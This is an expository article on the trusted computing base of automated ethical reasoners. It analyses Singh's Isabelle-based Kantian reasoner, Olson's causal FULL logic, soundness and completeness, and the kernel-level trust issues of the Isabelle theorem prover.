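# The Trusted Computing Base of Automated Ethical Decision Systems

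## What a trusted computing base is, and what an ethical reasoner is made of

An automated ethical decision system is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, either that an act is obligatory, permissible or prohibited, or that it is the best of those available. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that builds these programs, have designed them for robots and self-driving cars, and sometimes to address old philosophical disputes. Each verdict depends on a moral theory someone has written as a formula or scoring rule, facts someone has supplied about the world, a description of the case from a sensor or a person, and the software that draws the conclusion. An error in any of these components can make the verdict wrong without any visible sign of a problem. The system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose errors can do this.

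### The term in computer security

The term "trusted computing base" comes from military computing. In the late 1960s the US Defense Department began looking for ways to protect classified files on computers that many people shared, some of them from a distance. Nobody could check all the code on such a machine, but checking a small part would be enough if every request for a file had to pass through that part. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), a standard for rating computer products that engineers call the Orange Book, settled the vocabulary. It was first issued in August 1983 and revised in December 1985. It calls the "security-relevant portions" of a system its trusted computing base, which the glossary defines more fully as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that jointly enforce the system's security policy,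 the rules about who may read or change what.

The benefit is that components outside the checked part need not be trusted. In the best-protected products, according to the Department of Defense, "most of the components can be completely untrusted". A text editor on such a machine may be full of bugs, or a spy may have written it, and it still cannot show a secret file to a user without clearance, because the request for the file goes through the checked part. For this to work, every request must go through the checked part, which must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to analyse. Analysis takes a lot of work, and the more code there is, the more bugs the analysts will miss.

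The standard also makes correct enforcement depend on correct input. Someone has to enter each user's clearance and label each file with its level of secrecy, and if a clerk labels a secret file as public, even a flawless mechanism won't protect it. The Department of Defense also distinguished evaluating a product apart from its surroundings from certifying a system for a specific use, so a good rating did not establish that a product was fit for a particular job. Both points have close counterparts in machine ethics, where the "labels" are descriptions of moral situations and the surroundings may be a hospital ward or a road.

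A component is trusted if the rest of the system relies on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. An operating system with a known security hole is still trusted as long as people run it. Evidence gives trust a better foundation, and the Orange Book ranks systems partly by the kind of evidence behind them, mostly testing in the lower classes and increasingly rigorous analysis of the design in the higher ones. The strongest kind is mathematical proof. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the code of a small operating-system kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. Anyone relying on that result still has to trust the proof and the specification.

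### A test for membership

For an ethical system, the counterpart of the security policy is the requirement that no wrong verdict be accepted as right. A component belongs to the trusted base if its failure could lead to a wrong verdict being accepted even when all the other components work as they should.

A component belongs in the trusted computing base if it can fail in a way that produces a wrong verdict, even if its other failures produce no verdict at all. A program that reads English sentences may stop at a word it does not know and give no verdict. It may also lose the word "not", which may reverse the verdict, so it belongs in the base. By contrast, some theorem provers let a large search program propose proofs while a small kernel checks each step. Because the kernel rejects invalid steps, the search program can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem, so it stays outside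 the base.

The test covers only one failure at a time, so it classifies two independent checkers as untrusted if each can catch the other's mistakes, even though the system fails if both go wrong together. The result also depends on what is required of the system. If a late verdict counts as a failure, as it might for a car, the slow search program is back in the base.

Machine ethics has its own names for these components. Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) describes a reasoner that applies one of Kant's moral tests inside a theorem prover. The paper uses the terms "factual background" and "input parser" for what a security engineer might list as parts of a trusted base. Neither the paper nor the abstract of Singh's Harvard thesis of the same year contains the phrases "trusted computing base" or "trusted code base", and the term does not seem to be in common use elsewhere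 in machine ethics. Describing something as part of an ethical reasoner's trusted base therefore applies an outside term to it, and the claim should not be attributed to the people who built the system.

### The parts of an ethical reasoner

An invented case shows the parts in the order information passes through them. A hospital robot is about to give amoxicillin, a penicillin-family antibiotic, to a patient whose chart records a penicillin allergy, so the right verdict is "prohibited".

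| Part | What it contributes here | A failure that can let the drug through |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or text input | The words on the chart | The scanner misses the line about the allergy |
| Situation description | A formal statement that this patient is allergic to penicillin and that the proposed act is to give amoxicillin | The translation attaches the allergy to the patient in the next bed |
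| Background knowledge | Amoxicillin is a penicillin | The drug list puts amoxicillin in another family |
| Ethical axiom | It is prohibited to give a patient a drug from a family to which the patient is allergic | The formula mentions injections and forgets tablets |
| Logic engine | The step from these premises to "prohibited" | A bug lets the engine derive "permissible" |
| Output and action | The robot keeps the drawer locked | The controller confuses the codes for the two verdicts |

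Every part in the table meets the membership test, so all of them belong to the trusted computing base. Singh describes much the same chain as an "ethics engine", with an input parser before the moral test and an output parser after it, but built only the moral test.

Errors in some parts affect more verdicts than errors in others. A bad situation description spoils one verdict, but a bad entry in the drug list spoils every verdict that involves the drug, and may do so for years. Writing the situation description also takes moral judgement, because someone must decide whether the formal statement should mention that the patient is a child, has refused the drug, or will die without it. If the statement omits one of these facts, the engine will reach a correct verdict about a different act.

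The ethical axiom can be wrong because the formula misstates the theory it is meant to express, as in the table, or because the theory itself is mistaken. Tests against known cases may reveal the first kind of error, but inspecting the program cannot settle whether the theory is right. Singh acknowledges that the system rests on particular readings of Kant, and that people who reject them "will not trust my system's judgements". Other designs have many ethical axioms where Singh's has one. Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that many approaches write moral intuitions directly into the system as rules about acts, such as a rule against doing harm. Each of those rules must also be correct.

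Some programs cannot be divided into an axiom and a list of facts. One is Delphi, a neural network that its developers trained on people's moral judgements. An early version answered that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy, and Singh complains that nobody could explain why it gave that answer. Because Delphi has no separate axiom or facts, the trusted base includes the whole trained network, and the training data matter as much as any axiom would.

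### What a proof guarantees

Where the parts are separate, logic gives a precise account of what a correct engine is worth. Write $A$ for the ethical axiom, $K$ for the background knowledge, $S$ for the situation description and $V$ for a verdict. The notation $A, K, S \vdash V$ means that the engine can derive $V$ from the other three, and $A, K, S \models V$ means that $V$ really follows from them: there is no possible state of affairs in which $A$, $K$ and $S$ are all true and $V$ is false. An engine is sound if it proves only what follows:

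$$\text{if } A, K, S \vdash V, \text{ then } A, K, S \models V.$$

The guarantee is conditional. If $A$, $K$ and $S$ are correct and the engine is sound, then whatever the engine derives from them is correct. Soundness gives no assurance about $A$, $K$ and $S$ themselves. Two lines are enough to see the gap:

1. It is permissible to give a patient any drug to which the patient is not allergic, and this patient is not allergic to amoxicillin.
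2. Therefore it is permissible to give this patient amoxicillin.

The second line follows from the first, so a proof checker would accept the step. But the patient is allergic, so the first line and the verdict are both false.

Contradictory premises are a related error that is easier to catch. In classical logic, every statement follows from them, so the engine can prove both that the drug is prohibited and that it is permissible. Software can guard against this by finding a possible state of affairs in which all the premises are true, and Singh ran such a check after adding the Kantian axiom to the logic. Passing the check rules out only contradiction, so it would not catch the premise about the allergy, which is consistent.

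### When the engine finds nothing

Soundness concerns the proofs that the engine finds. Completeness is the converse property, that the engine can prove everything that follows:

$$\text{if } A, K, S \models V, \text{ then } A, K, S \vdash V.$$

Whether the trusted base needs completeness depends on what the system does when it finds no proof. If a system reports a prohibition only when it has proved one, and otherwise passes the case to a nurse, soundness is enough. A missed proof makes the system less useful but does not produce a false verdict. Soundness is also enough for a cautious robot that gives a drug only after proving that it may. A missed proof then means that the robot withholds the drug, which may be bad for the patient, but the robot has not accepted a false proof. Completeness matters if the robot instead treats "no prohibition found" as "permissible", because a sound but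 incomplete engine can miss a prohibition and the robot can then give a drug it should not.

Completeness is also hard to benefit from in practice. Complete engines exist for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", but they may run forever when no proof exists. A working robot has to stop the search after some seconds, and a search that stopped early does not show whether a proof was one step away or did not exist.

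If a complete engine with all the time it needs derives no prohibition, then none follows from $A$, $K$ and $S$, but the act may still be impermissible. For example, if the entry saying that amoxicillin is a penicillin is missing, the remaining premises are true and the engine makes no mistake, yet it derives no prohibition and the patient gets the drug. To conclude from this result that an act is permissible, one needs premises that are true and that omit nothing that would have grounded a prohibition. That seems to me much more demanding than requiring only true premises.

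Some designs specify in the logic itself how to treat missing information. Wright's *Rightful Machines* proposes answer set programming for conflicts of obligation in machines such as self-driving cars. This is a form of non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion, and its rules can treat a statement as false when nothing supports it. A reviewer can see that assumption in the program, but the premises must still be complete enough to justify it.

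### Two kinds of design

A consequence-based design judges acts by the predicted value of their outcomes. It needs a world model, which is a representation used to predict what will follow from each act, and a scoring rule for the results. In the usual version the score of an act $a$ is its expected value,

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the system does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the value of that outcome. The scoring rule takes the place of the ethical axiom, and the world model takes over much of the work of the background knowledge. Suppose that a cure is worth 10 points and has a probability of 0.9, that an allergic reaction costs 100 points, and that withholding the drug scores zero. Giving the drug then scores $9 - 100p$, where $p$ is the probability of a reaction, and the verdict changes at $p = 0.09$. A world model that puts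 $p$ at 0.05 when the true figure is 0.15 turns a score of −6 into +4 and recommends the drug, with every sum done correctly.

A rule-based design judges acts by whether they satisfy stated duties or principles, such as the rule about allergies or Kant's demand that a person's principle be one on which everybody could act. The system need not add up all the act's possible consequences, which is why Singh argues that a Kantian reasoner requires far less knowledge of the world than a consequentialist one. But a rule-based system still needs some facts. It cannot apply the rule about allergies without information on what the patient is allergic to and which family the drug belongs to. *Taking Principles Seriously* makes this dependence explicit by counting an act as ethical only if certain "test propositions" are empirically true.

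## A Kantian reasoner in a theorem prover

Singh's reasoner runs inside Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can also search for them. It extends the dyadic deontic logic of Carmo and Jones, in which $O\{A \mid B\}$ means that $A$ is obligatory in context $B$. It is small enough to check by hand. The paper prints the reasoner's main definitions and three complete proofs, and the proof steps name the assumptions they use, so a reader can compare these with the assumptions Singh meant the system to need.

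Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on principles, or "maxims", that everybody could act on. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when not everybody could act on a maxim. On one reading, the act becomes impossible. If everyone made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending and nobody could make such a promise. This reading has trouble with violence. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep, and killing stays possible however many people do it. Singh therefore follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if its universal adoption would defeat its own purpose. The mother has to be alive to sleep, and if all mothers acted as she does, her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

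### From Kant's rule to an axiom

Singh writes a maxim $M$ as a triple $(C, A, G)$, which means "in circumstances $C$, do act $A$ for goal $G$". For the false promise, $C$ is being short of cash, $A$ is falsely promising to repay a loan, and $G$ is getting easy money. The circumstances and the goal are true or false in a possible world, which is one complete way things could be. The act needs a person as well, so $A(s)$ stands for "person $s$ does the act". Two definitions, taken at a given world, build on this:

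$$\text{will}(M,s) \equiv C \to A(s)$$

$$\text{effective}(M,s) \equiv \text{will}(M,s) \leftrightarrow G$$

To will a maxim is to do its act if its circumstances hold. A maxim is effective for a person if its goal comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim. The double arrow in this definition means only that two statements are both true or both false, not that one causes the other. In a world where Ann claps at dawn and the sun then rises, the maxim "at dawn, clap to make the sun rise" counts as effective for her.

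A maxim fails Kant's test if it is ineffective in every world where everyone wills it:

$$\text{not universalizable}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,\big[(\forall p\ \text{will}(M,p)) \to \neg\,\text{effective}(M,s)\big]$$

The ethical axiom then covers all maxims and all people:

$$\text{well-formed}(M,s) \to \big(\text{not universalizable}(M,s) \to \text{prohibited}(M,s)\big)$$

The axiom yields a prohibition when a maxim fails the test, but no clause yields a permission when a maxim passes.

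This takes about 100 lines of code on top of the base logic. The code introduces persons and maxims, abbreviates the definitions, supplies helper facts for later proofs, and adds the axiom. The abbreviations only shorten formulas, but the axiom lets the system reach verdicts that the base logic could not. Singh used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models (states of affairs that make given formulas true or false), to confirm that the axiom does not already follow from the base logic. Nitpick found a model with one world and one person in which the base logic holds and the Formula of Universal Law does not.

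Singh added the requirement that a maxim be well-formed after finding that the axiom was inconsistent if it also covered maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The paper does not give the derivation, but one is easy to construct if a prohibition is an obligation not to do the act in the circumstances. One example is the maxim "When everyone is eating breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to draw a round square", with Ann as the agent. Everyone wills this maxim in every world, because whenever the circumstances hold they are all eating already. The goal never comes about, so the maxim is never effective, and the axiom prohibits it. Ann is then obligated not to be eating breakfast in a context where she is eating breakfast. The base logic rules out obligations that nobody could meet, so the system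 has proved a contradiction.

If contradictory premises let the engine prove both $P$ and not-$P$, it can also prove any verdict $V$. "$P$ or $V$" follows from $P$, and not-$P$ rules out $P$, so $V$ must be true. Singh excluded the badly formed maxims and concluded that a principle such as "do X when doing X, for the sake of X" is the wrong kind of thing for Kant's test to judge, because it cannot guide anyone.

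### The proof that lying is prohibited

The triple for a false promise does not include the information that lenders stop believing people. Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, raised this difficulty early. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) warned that a bare consistency test on maxims might be vacuous and forbid only the obviously contradictory ones, and suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2006) set out three ways the test might work. It could deduce acts directly from facts, use common-sense reasoning in a logic that allows conclusions to be withdrawn, or resemble the way people revise their beliefs. Adding common sense makes the test useful, but every added rule can be wrong and so becomes part of the trusted base.

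Singh's proof about lying has four assumptions of substance:

- The maxim is well-formed.
- The maxim is a lie, meaning that the act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires that someone believe it.
- If everyone utters a given false statement, nobody believes that statement. Singh calls this the "convention of trust".
- The circumstances hold in every world under consideration.

The intended argument starts from the assumption that everyone wills the maxim. The circumstances hold, so everyone utters the falsehood, and by the convention of trust nobody believes it. The goal requires belief, so it fails. The maxim is therefore ineffective when universal, and the axiom prohibits it.

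On this argument, each assumption can make the verdict wrong in a different way. If nobody has established that the maxim is well-formed, the axiom does not apply and the system cannot derive the prohibition. Without the definition of a lie, the engine cannot connect the act to uttering a falsehood or the goal to being believed, so it also finds no prohibition. A wrong definition does more harm than a missing one. If it omitted the goal of being believed, the system could not distinguish a swindle from a joke.

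The convention of trust is the only fact about human behaviour in the list. Without it, the argument stops at "everyone utters the falsehood". If the convention is false, the engine can still prove that the lie is prohibited, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe the verdict. If listeners were gullible enough to keep believing a statement that everyone utters falsely, the liar could still achieve their purpose, and the maxim would pass on Korsgaard's reading. Singh regards the convention as uncontroversial, and as written it is very cautious because it applies only when literally everyone utters the falsehood.

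The assumption about circumstances can change the verdict, though Singh describes it in a comment as a technical detail. In a world where the circumstances do not hold, everyone wills the maxim automatically, because "if $C$ then $A$" is true whenever $C$ is false. If the goal happens to be achieved there for some other reason, the maxim counts as effective in that world. A maxim fails the test only if it is ineffective in every world where everyone wills it, so a single such world would block the prohibition. If the circumstances do not hold in the real case, the verdict does not apply to it.

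### What the printed proofs use

Singh presents Isabelle's ability to list the facts used in a proof as a reason to trust the system, but the lists do not match the intended arguments.

| Verdict | Assumptions used | Assumptions stated but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | The maxim is well-formed; the circumstances hold | The definition of a lie; the convention of trust |
| Joking is permissible | The maxim is well-formed; the definition of a joke | The convention of trust; the circumstances hold |
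| Lying to the murderer is permissible | The murderer's maxim is well-formed; a murderer is at the door | Your own maxim is well-formed; all the assumptions about belief |

Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited without using what a lie is or how people respond to liars. The explanation seems to lie in the formula for well-formedness. In English, Singh's condition is that the circumstances do not contain the act and goal. The printed formula is

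$$\text{well-formed}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,\big[\neg(C \to G) \wedge \neg(C \to A(s))\big].$$

In classical logic, "if $C$ then $G$" is false at a world only when $C$ is true there and $G$ is false. The formula requires this conditional, and the corresponding one for the act, to be false at every world. A maxim is thus well-formed for a person only if the circumstances hold in all worlds, the person does the act in none of them, and the goal comes about in none of them. The English condition is far weaker because its "not" stands outside "in every world" rather than inside. It requires only some world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and some world where they hold without the act.

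From the strong version a surprising result follows in three steps:

1. If $M$ is well-formed for $s$, then in every world $C$ is true and $A(s)$ is false, so $s$ does not will $M$.
2. "Everyone wills $M$" is therefore false in every world. A conditional with a false first half is true, so $M$ counts as not universalizable.
3. By the axiom, $M$ is prohibited for $s$.

This reasoning does not depend on what $M$ is about. If "When a child is lost, I will take her home so that she is safe" is well-formed under the definition as printed, it is prohibited on the same grounds as lying.

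This argument relies on the definitions as printed in the paper, so it might not apply to the code if the two differ. The rest of the paper is consistent with the argument, though. The steps of the lying proof need only the assumptions the argument needs, plus one that is redundant because well-formedness, as printed, already implies that the circumstances hold everywhere. Nitpick's model in which the Formula of Universal Law fails is also as expected, with a single world where the circumstances hold, the act is not done and the goal is not achieved. Isabelle made no mistake. The conclusion about lying follows from the premises, and most people would agree with it, which may be why its derivation attracted no attention.

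Moving the quantifier would make the formula match the English. Someone would then have to rerun the proofs and the consistency check, and some might fail.

### Jokes and the murderer at the door

Critics of Kant complain that a ban on lying also bans jokes that involve saying something false. Korsgaard replies that a joke aims to amuse, and amusement does not depend on anyone being deceived. Singh accordingly defines a joke as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal does not require anyone to believe it.

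On the intended argument, the verdict depends entirely on the definition. The convention of trust still holds, but it no longer matters, because a joke can be funny even if nobody believes it. If whoever describes the case gets the goal wrong, the verdict flips. For example, an April Fool's prank also aims at amusement, but it works only if the victim believes it, so a description that mentions only the amusement would lead the reasoner to treat the prank as a joke.

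Isabelle's proof that joking is permissible uses the definition and the assumption that the maxim is well-formed. It does not use the Formula of Universal Law, so the system derived the permission without applying Kant's test. Because the maxim is assumed to be well-formed, the axiom also makes it prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, the assumptions contradict the axiom, and together they imply any verdict. If it has some weaker meaning, the system can prove that joking is both permissible and prohibited.

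The paper describes the joke's goal in words, but the conflict probably comes from formalizing it with the arrow that the other definitions use. "The goal does not require belief" would become "not (if $G$, then someone believes the statement)", which is true only in a world where the goal is achieved and nobody believes the statement. Well-formedness has already excluded every world where the goal is achieved, so no maxim could meet both conditions.

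In the older problem of the murderer at the door, Bill comes looking for Sara, his intended victim, who is hiding in your house. The objection is that lying to him fails Kant's test, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house. Korsgaard answers that Bill cannot reveal his intentions. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* makes explicit that her answer requires you to know those intentions and Bill to believe that you don't. He therefore does not expect you to lie, and the lie would still work if everyone in your position told it. Korsgaard accepts that the argument fails if the murderer is open about his plans, and thinks you should then refuse to answer.

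Singh turns this into three assumptions about belief. First, protecting Sara requires that Bill believe she is out. Second, people do not believe a sentence if they think the speaker is lying. Third, if everyone adopts a maxim, anyone who thinks you believe you are in the circumstances it covers expects you to act on it. Singh considers the third assumption the most demanding. In the intended argument, the lie stays effective because Bill does not think you believe he is a murderer. If he does think so, he expects the lie and searches the house.

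The proof uses none of the three. According to a comment in Singh's code, they go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar. That would explain why the system finds no prohibition, but not how it proves permission, which needs premises of its own that the axiom does not supply. The proof uses only two assumptions, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door, and neither is a reason why you may lie. So the permission comes either from the way the code words the two maxims, which the printed proof does not spell out, or from a contradiction between the two assumptions. Either way, deleting all the system's information about Bill's beliefs would not change the verdict.

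The full list also includes an assumption that the proof does not use, namely that your own maxim is well-formed. Together with the axiom as printed, this assumption implies that your lie is prohibited, so the stated assumptions again support opposite verdicts. A user can test for such conflicts by asking Isabelle to prove the reverse verdict from the same assumptions. If Isabelle succeeds, the assumptions or the axiom need repair, and neither verdict should be believed.

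### What the consistency check and the tests show

Singh used Nitpick to check the finished axiom for consistency, and it found a model with one world and two people in which all the axioms hold. One such model is enough to rule out the inconsistency that badly formed maxims had caused.

Nitpick's check covers only the axioms, not the assumptions made within the proofs about jokes and the murderer. A separate check would have to find a model that satisfies those assumptions together with the axioms, and for jokes, no such model exists under the printed definitions. A model with only one world is also poorly suited to exposing the problem with well-formedness, because "not in every world" and "in no world" mean the same thing when there is only one world.

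Singh also uses eight tests as evidence, each checking for a property that a Kantian system ought to have. The base logic passes none. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, which Singh implemented in Isabelle for the comparison, passes two, and Singh's own passes all eight. Kroy's version treats an act permissible for one person as permissible for everyone. The two tests it passes check that obligations apply to all people alike and that the formula is stronger than the base logic.

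The score is weaker evidence than it looks. Singh wrote the tests, drawing on moral intuition and the philosophical literature, and checked the formalization against them while building it, so a perfect score was the goal of the method. One test checks whether the system represents maxims at all, which neither rival was designed to do. Two other tests overlap. Singh proves that if "you must do A and B" is equivalent to "you must do A and you must do B", then obligations cannot contradict each other, so any system that passes the first test also passes the second.

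It matters more here that none of the tests checks whether the system can permit an act. Three of them check whether it can prohibit, respectively, acts that cannot be universal, convention-dependent acts such as promising, and natural acts such as killing. A reasoner that prohibited every well-formed maxim would pass those three, and a single test of an innocent act, such as taking the lost child home, could have exposed it.

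### Whoever words the maxim

Even if all these formulas were right, someone would still have to write down the maxim, and that person can often decide the verdict through its wording. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopts this maxim, only people called John Doe lie, so lenders still trust everyone else, and the maxim passes although it should fail. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. To reject the maxim because a person's name is morally irrelevant, the system would need a definition of relevance, which Singh leaves to future work.

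The wording of a maxim can also make an innocent act seem wrong. In another of Singh's examples, a man plans to marry another man so that they can share their lives, and his maxim begins "When I am a man". Critics of Kant have argued that this maxim fails because sexual reproduction would end if all men acted on it. Kantians often answer that the proper maxim begins "When I love a man", which passes. Recognizing that this wording is better requires knowing that people generally marry for love. Such a choice can matter a great deal. In Singh's drone example, a drone has to determine whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, and whoever formulates the maxim must decide whether to mention the hospital.

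Kant's theory gives a human agent some protection against misstated maxims. In the philosopher Millgram's account of how present-day Kantians apply the test, the agent first identifies the maxim, which has to capture the agent's own understanding of the act and the reason for it. A swindler who cites his name in his maxim is therefore being dishonest about his principle. A program that receives its maxims from an input parser has no such understanding for the maxim to capture. Singh suggests that future systems could use rules of "moral closeness" or learn maxims by machine learning. Either would add a component to the trusted base, and a good deal of the moral reasoning would happen in that component.

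### Olson's causal version

Olson's April 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, responds to tailoring by leaving circumstances out of the maxim. In the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), a maxim has only an act and a purpose, as in "I will do this for that", so John Doe can no longer put his name in the circumstances.

The difficulty then lies in describing the act. Olson observes that a murder can also be accurately described as the destruction of a collection of cells, and that a maxim worded that way might be judged permissible. He grants that finding the right description probably still requires moral intuition.

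FULL shares Korsgaard's reading with Singh's system but treats effectiveness as a matter of cause. Anyone who acts on a maxim must take the act to be a cause of the purpose, and the test looks for a clash with that commitment. Write $\Gamma$ for the background facts and $UL(M)$ for the universal law of the maxim, which is that everyone with the purpose does the act. For an agent $a$,

$$\Gamma \vdash \text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot,$$

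where $\bot$ is a contradiction. In words, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from willing both the maxim and its universal law.

Olson works through false promising, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping anyone. In the first, Karli wants to travel and considers promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. The proof needs these facts:

- Someone other than Karli wants money for travel.
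- Promising to repay brings in travel money only if the person who hears the promise believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.
- A false promise is a kind of promise.

Olson describes such background as non-normative because it contains no claims about what anyone ought to do. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Someone else does want travel money, so the world she wills contains a false promise. Nobody in that world believes promises, so promising does not bring in money. But in willing her own maxim, she also wills that her false promise will bring in money. Olson's rules for a rational will forbid her to will both a statement and its negation, so the maxim is impermissible.

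The third fact is too strong because it means that one false promise anywhere ends all belief in promises. Karli's maxim includes making a false promise to Jan, so that promise alone destroys the trust it relies on, and the contradiction appears before anyone universalizes the maxim. The maxim remains impermissible even without the universal law and the fact about other travellers. The contradiction therefore shows that Karli's plan cannot work, which is different from showing that it could not work for everybody.

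The logic also forbids the maxim of a borrower who fully intends to repay, if the background includes the true statement that someone has once made a false promise. By the third fact, nobody then believes promises, and by the second, no promise brings in travel money. The honest borrower must nevertheless take the promise to be a cause of getting the money, which contradicts this. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional betrayal, a point he credits to Powers, and that "all" and "some" are too coarse to express this. He plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

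Omissions affect the two systems differently. Singh's system must prove that an act is permissible, whereas FULL permits an act when the facts yield no contradiction, much like the hospital robot that treats "no prohibition found" as "permissible". Olson has a cautious default, which treats a maxim as impermissible if the logic cannot prove it permissible. This helps if a search for contradictions runs out of time, but if a fact is missing, there may be no contradiction to find. Olson also worked his proofs by hand, so readers have to do the checking that Isabelle does for Singh.

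The murder case shows the risk most plainly. Karli plans to kill Jan, the other candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. Olson derives a contradiction partly from the universal law. Someone else wants to be hired over Karli, so in the world she wills, that person murders her. Olson also needs the fact that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. Without that fact, his contradiction disappears, and the logic permits Karli to kill Jan unless something else in the background produces another contradiction.

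## The theorem prover underneath: Isabelle/HOL and the LogiKEy framework

The value of Isabelle's check of Singh's proofs depends on software and logic that Singh adopted from others. The lower layer is Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle that works in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL extends first-order logic by letting "all" and "some" range over properties and functions as well as objects. The deontic logic is a set of definitions and axioms built on top of this layer, using the technique behind the LogiKEy framework.

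### How the kernel guards a proof

Isabelle's design goes back to LCF, a prover that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. LCF's users could write their own programs to construct proofs, and Paulson (2017), the creator of Isabelle, writes that such code "does not compromise correctness". This is because the programming language, ML, gives every value a type, such as number or text, and prevents programs from using a value of one type as another. Isabelle has a type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can make a value of that type. One of them takes the theorems "if P then Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". If a buggy program calls it with "if P then Q" and "R", the function returns an error instead of a theorem.

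Isabelle's sledgehammer tool relies on this protection. It sends a problem to several large automatic provers outside Isabelle. When one reports success, Isabelle uses the result as a hint about which facts are needed and rebuilds the proof through the kernel. If the outside prover made a mistake, the rebuilding fails. Other proof assistants work in a similar way. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), about a project in the proof assistant Lean, equates the kernel with the "trusted computing base" and gives the same reason for leaving the automation outside it.

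Isabelle's kernel is not especially small, though. In a 2015 debate with Weber and Nipkow on the Isabelle mailing list about the system's reliability, its lead developer, Makarius Wenzel, rated several provers on the size of their critical code. He gave three pluses to Cambridge LCF, Paulson's version of LCF from around 1985, and one to Isabelle. Isabelle's kernel includes extra features, such as an algorithm for matching formulas that contain unknown functions. Wenzel also conceded that it is not immediately clear which program files belong to the kernel, so an auditor would first have to work that out.

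### What the kernel does not check

A user can declare any formula an axiom, and the kernel then accepts it without proof. Singh's Formula of Universal Law entered the system this way. Isabelle also accepts theorems from "oracles", programs whose answers it does not recheck, although it records which theorems depend on them. One oracle, normalization by evaluation, simplifies expressions by compiling and running them, which is faster than taking each step through the kernel. It could yield false positives because it handled some formulas with variable types incompletely, according to *tuned NEWS* (wenzelm, 2025), a change to Isabelle's release notes. *Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig and Nipkow, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that the method returns correct results, but the proof covers a mathematical model of the evaluator, and the fault was in the program that people ran.

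Unfinished proofs can also introduce errors. The command "sorry" tells Isabelle to accept a step without proof for now, so that the user can work on something else. The batch build, which people run to confirm that a whole development checks, is supposed to reject it, but the default settings in Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, let it through. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced this to a confusion of options, and a corrected release followed in January. Until then, the build could have accepted a moral verdict whose only proof was "sorry".

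People also have to read the statement that Isabelle proved. Isabelle lets users define their own notation, so the formula on the screen may differ from the one in the kernel. A file could display the internal constant for "permissible" as "prohibited", and every proof would still check. During the 2015 debate, Mark Adams, who had written a prover with this danger in mind, warned that flaws in the display code of most systems make such confusion possible. A statement can also be wrong without any deception. The misplaced "not" in Singh's definition of well-formedness was visible on the page.

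The kernel depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. In December 2025 the Isabelle developers updated their ML compiler to fix what *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025) calls "a serious problem" in an arithmetic operation on large whole numbers. The problem mattered for programs generated from Isabelle theories. A robot running such a program would depend on that operation even if every theorem about the program were correct.

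Nitpick, the model finder used for Singh's consistency check, also bypasses the kernel because it produces models rather than theorems. A bug in Nitpick could therefore make inconsistent axioms look consistent. Singh's model has one world and two people, so a reader could check it by hand.

### Writing "obligatory" in higher-order logic

LogiKEy was developed because there are many deontic logics but few programs that can reason in them, and each new program would be one more thing to trust. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) proposes defining the deontic logic inside HOL and reusing HOL's existing provers. It divides the work into three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the particular application. The finished reasoner would assess each critical action chosen by an AI planner before the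 machine carries it out.

Standard deontic logic, the simplest of these logics, reads "it is obligatory that $p$" as "$p$ is true in every ideal world". Write $R\,w\,v$ for "$v$ is ideal from the standpoint of $w$". A statement then becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. If $g$ is "the robot gives amoxicillin", then $g\,w$ means that the robot gives it in world $w$. The notation $\lambda w$ marks the input of a function, and two definitions are enough for an example:

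$$\text{not} := \lambda\varphi.\,\lambda w.\ \neg(\varphi\,w) \qquad\quad O := \lambda\varphi.\,\lambda w.\ \forall v\,(R\,w\,v \to \varphi\,v)$$

The formula $O(\text{not } g)$, "it is obligatory that the robot not give amoxicillin", translates as follows:

1. "Not $g$" becomes $\lambda w.\ \neg(g\,w)$.
2. Putting that into the definition of $O$ gives $\lambda w.\ \forall v\,(R\,w\,v \to \neg(g\,v))$.
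3. To claim that the obligation holds in every world is to claim $\forall w\,\forall v\,(R\,w\,v \to \neg(g\,v))$.

The last line is an ordinary formula about worlds with no deontic operator, so a prover that has no rules for duties can work on it. HOL is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine the validity of every formula in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues point out that translations of simple modal formulas fall into a decidable fragment.

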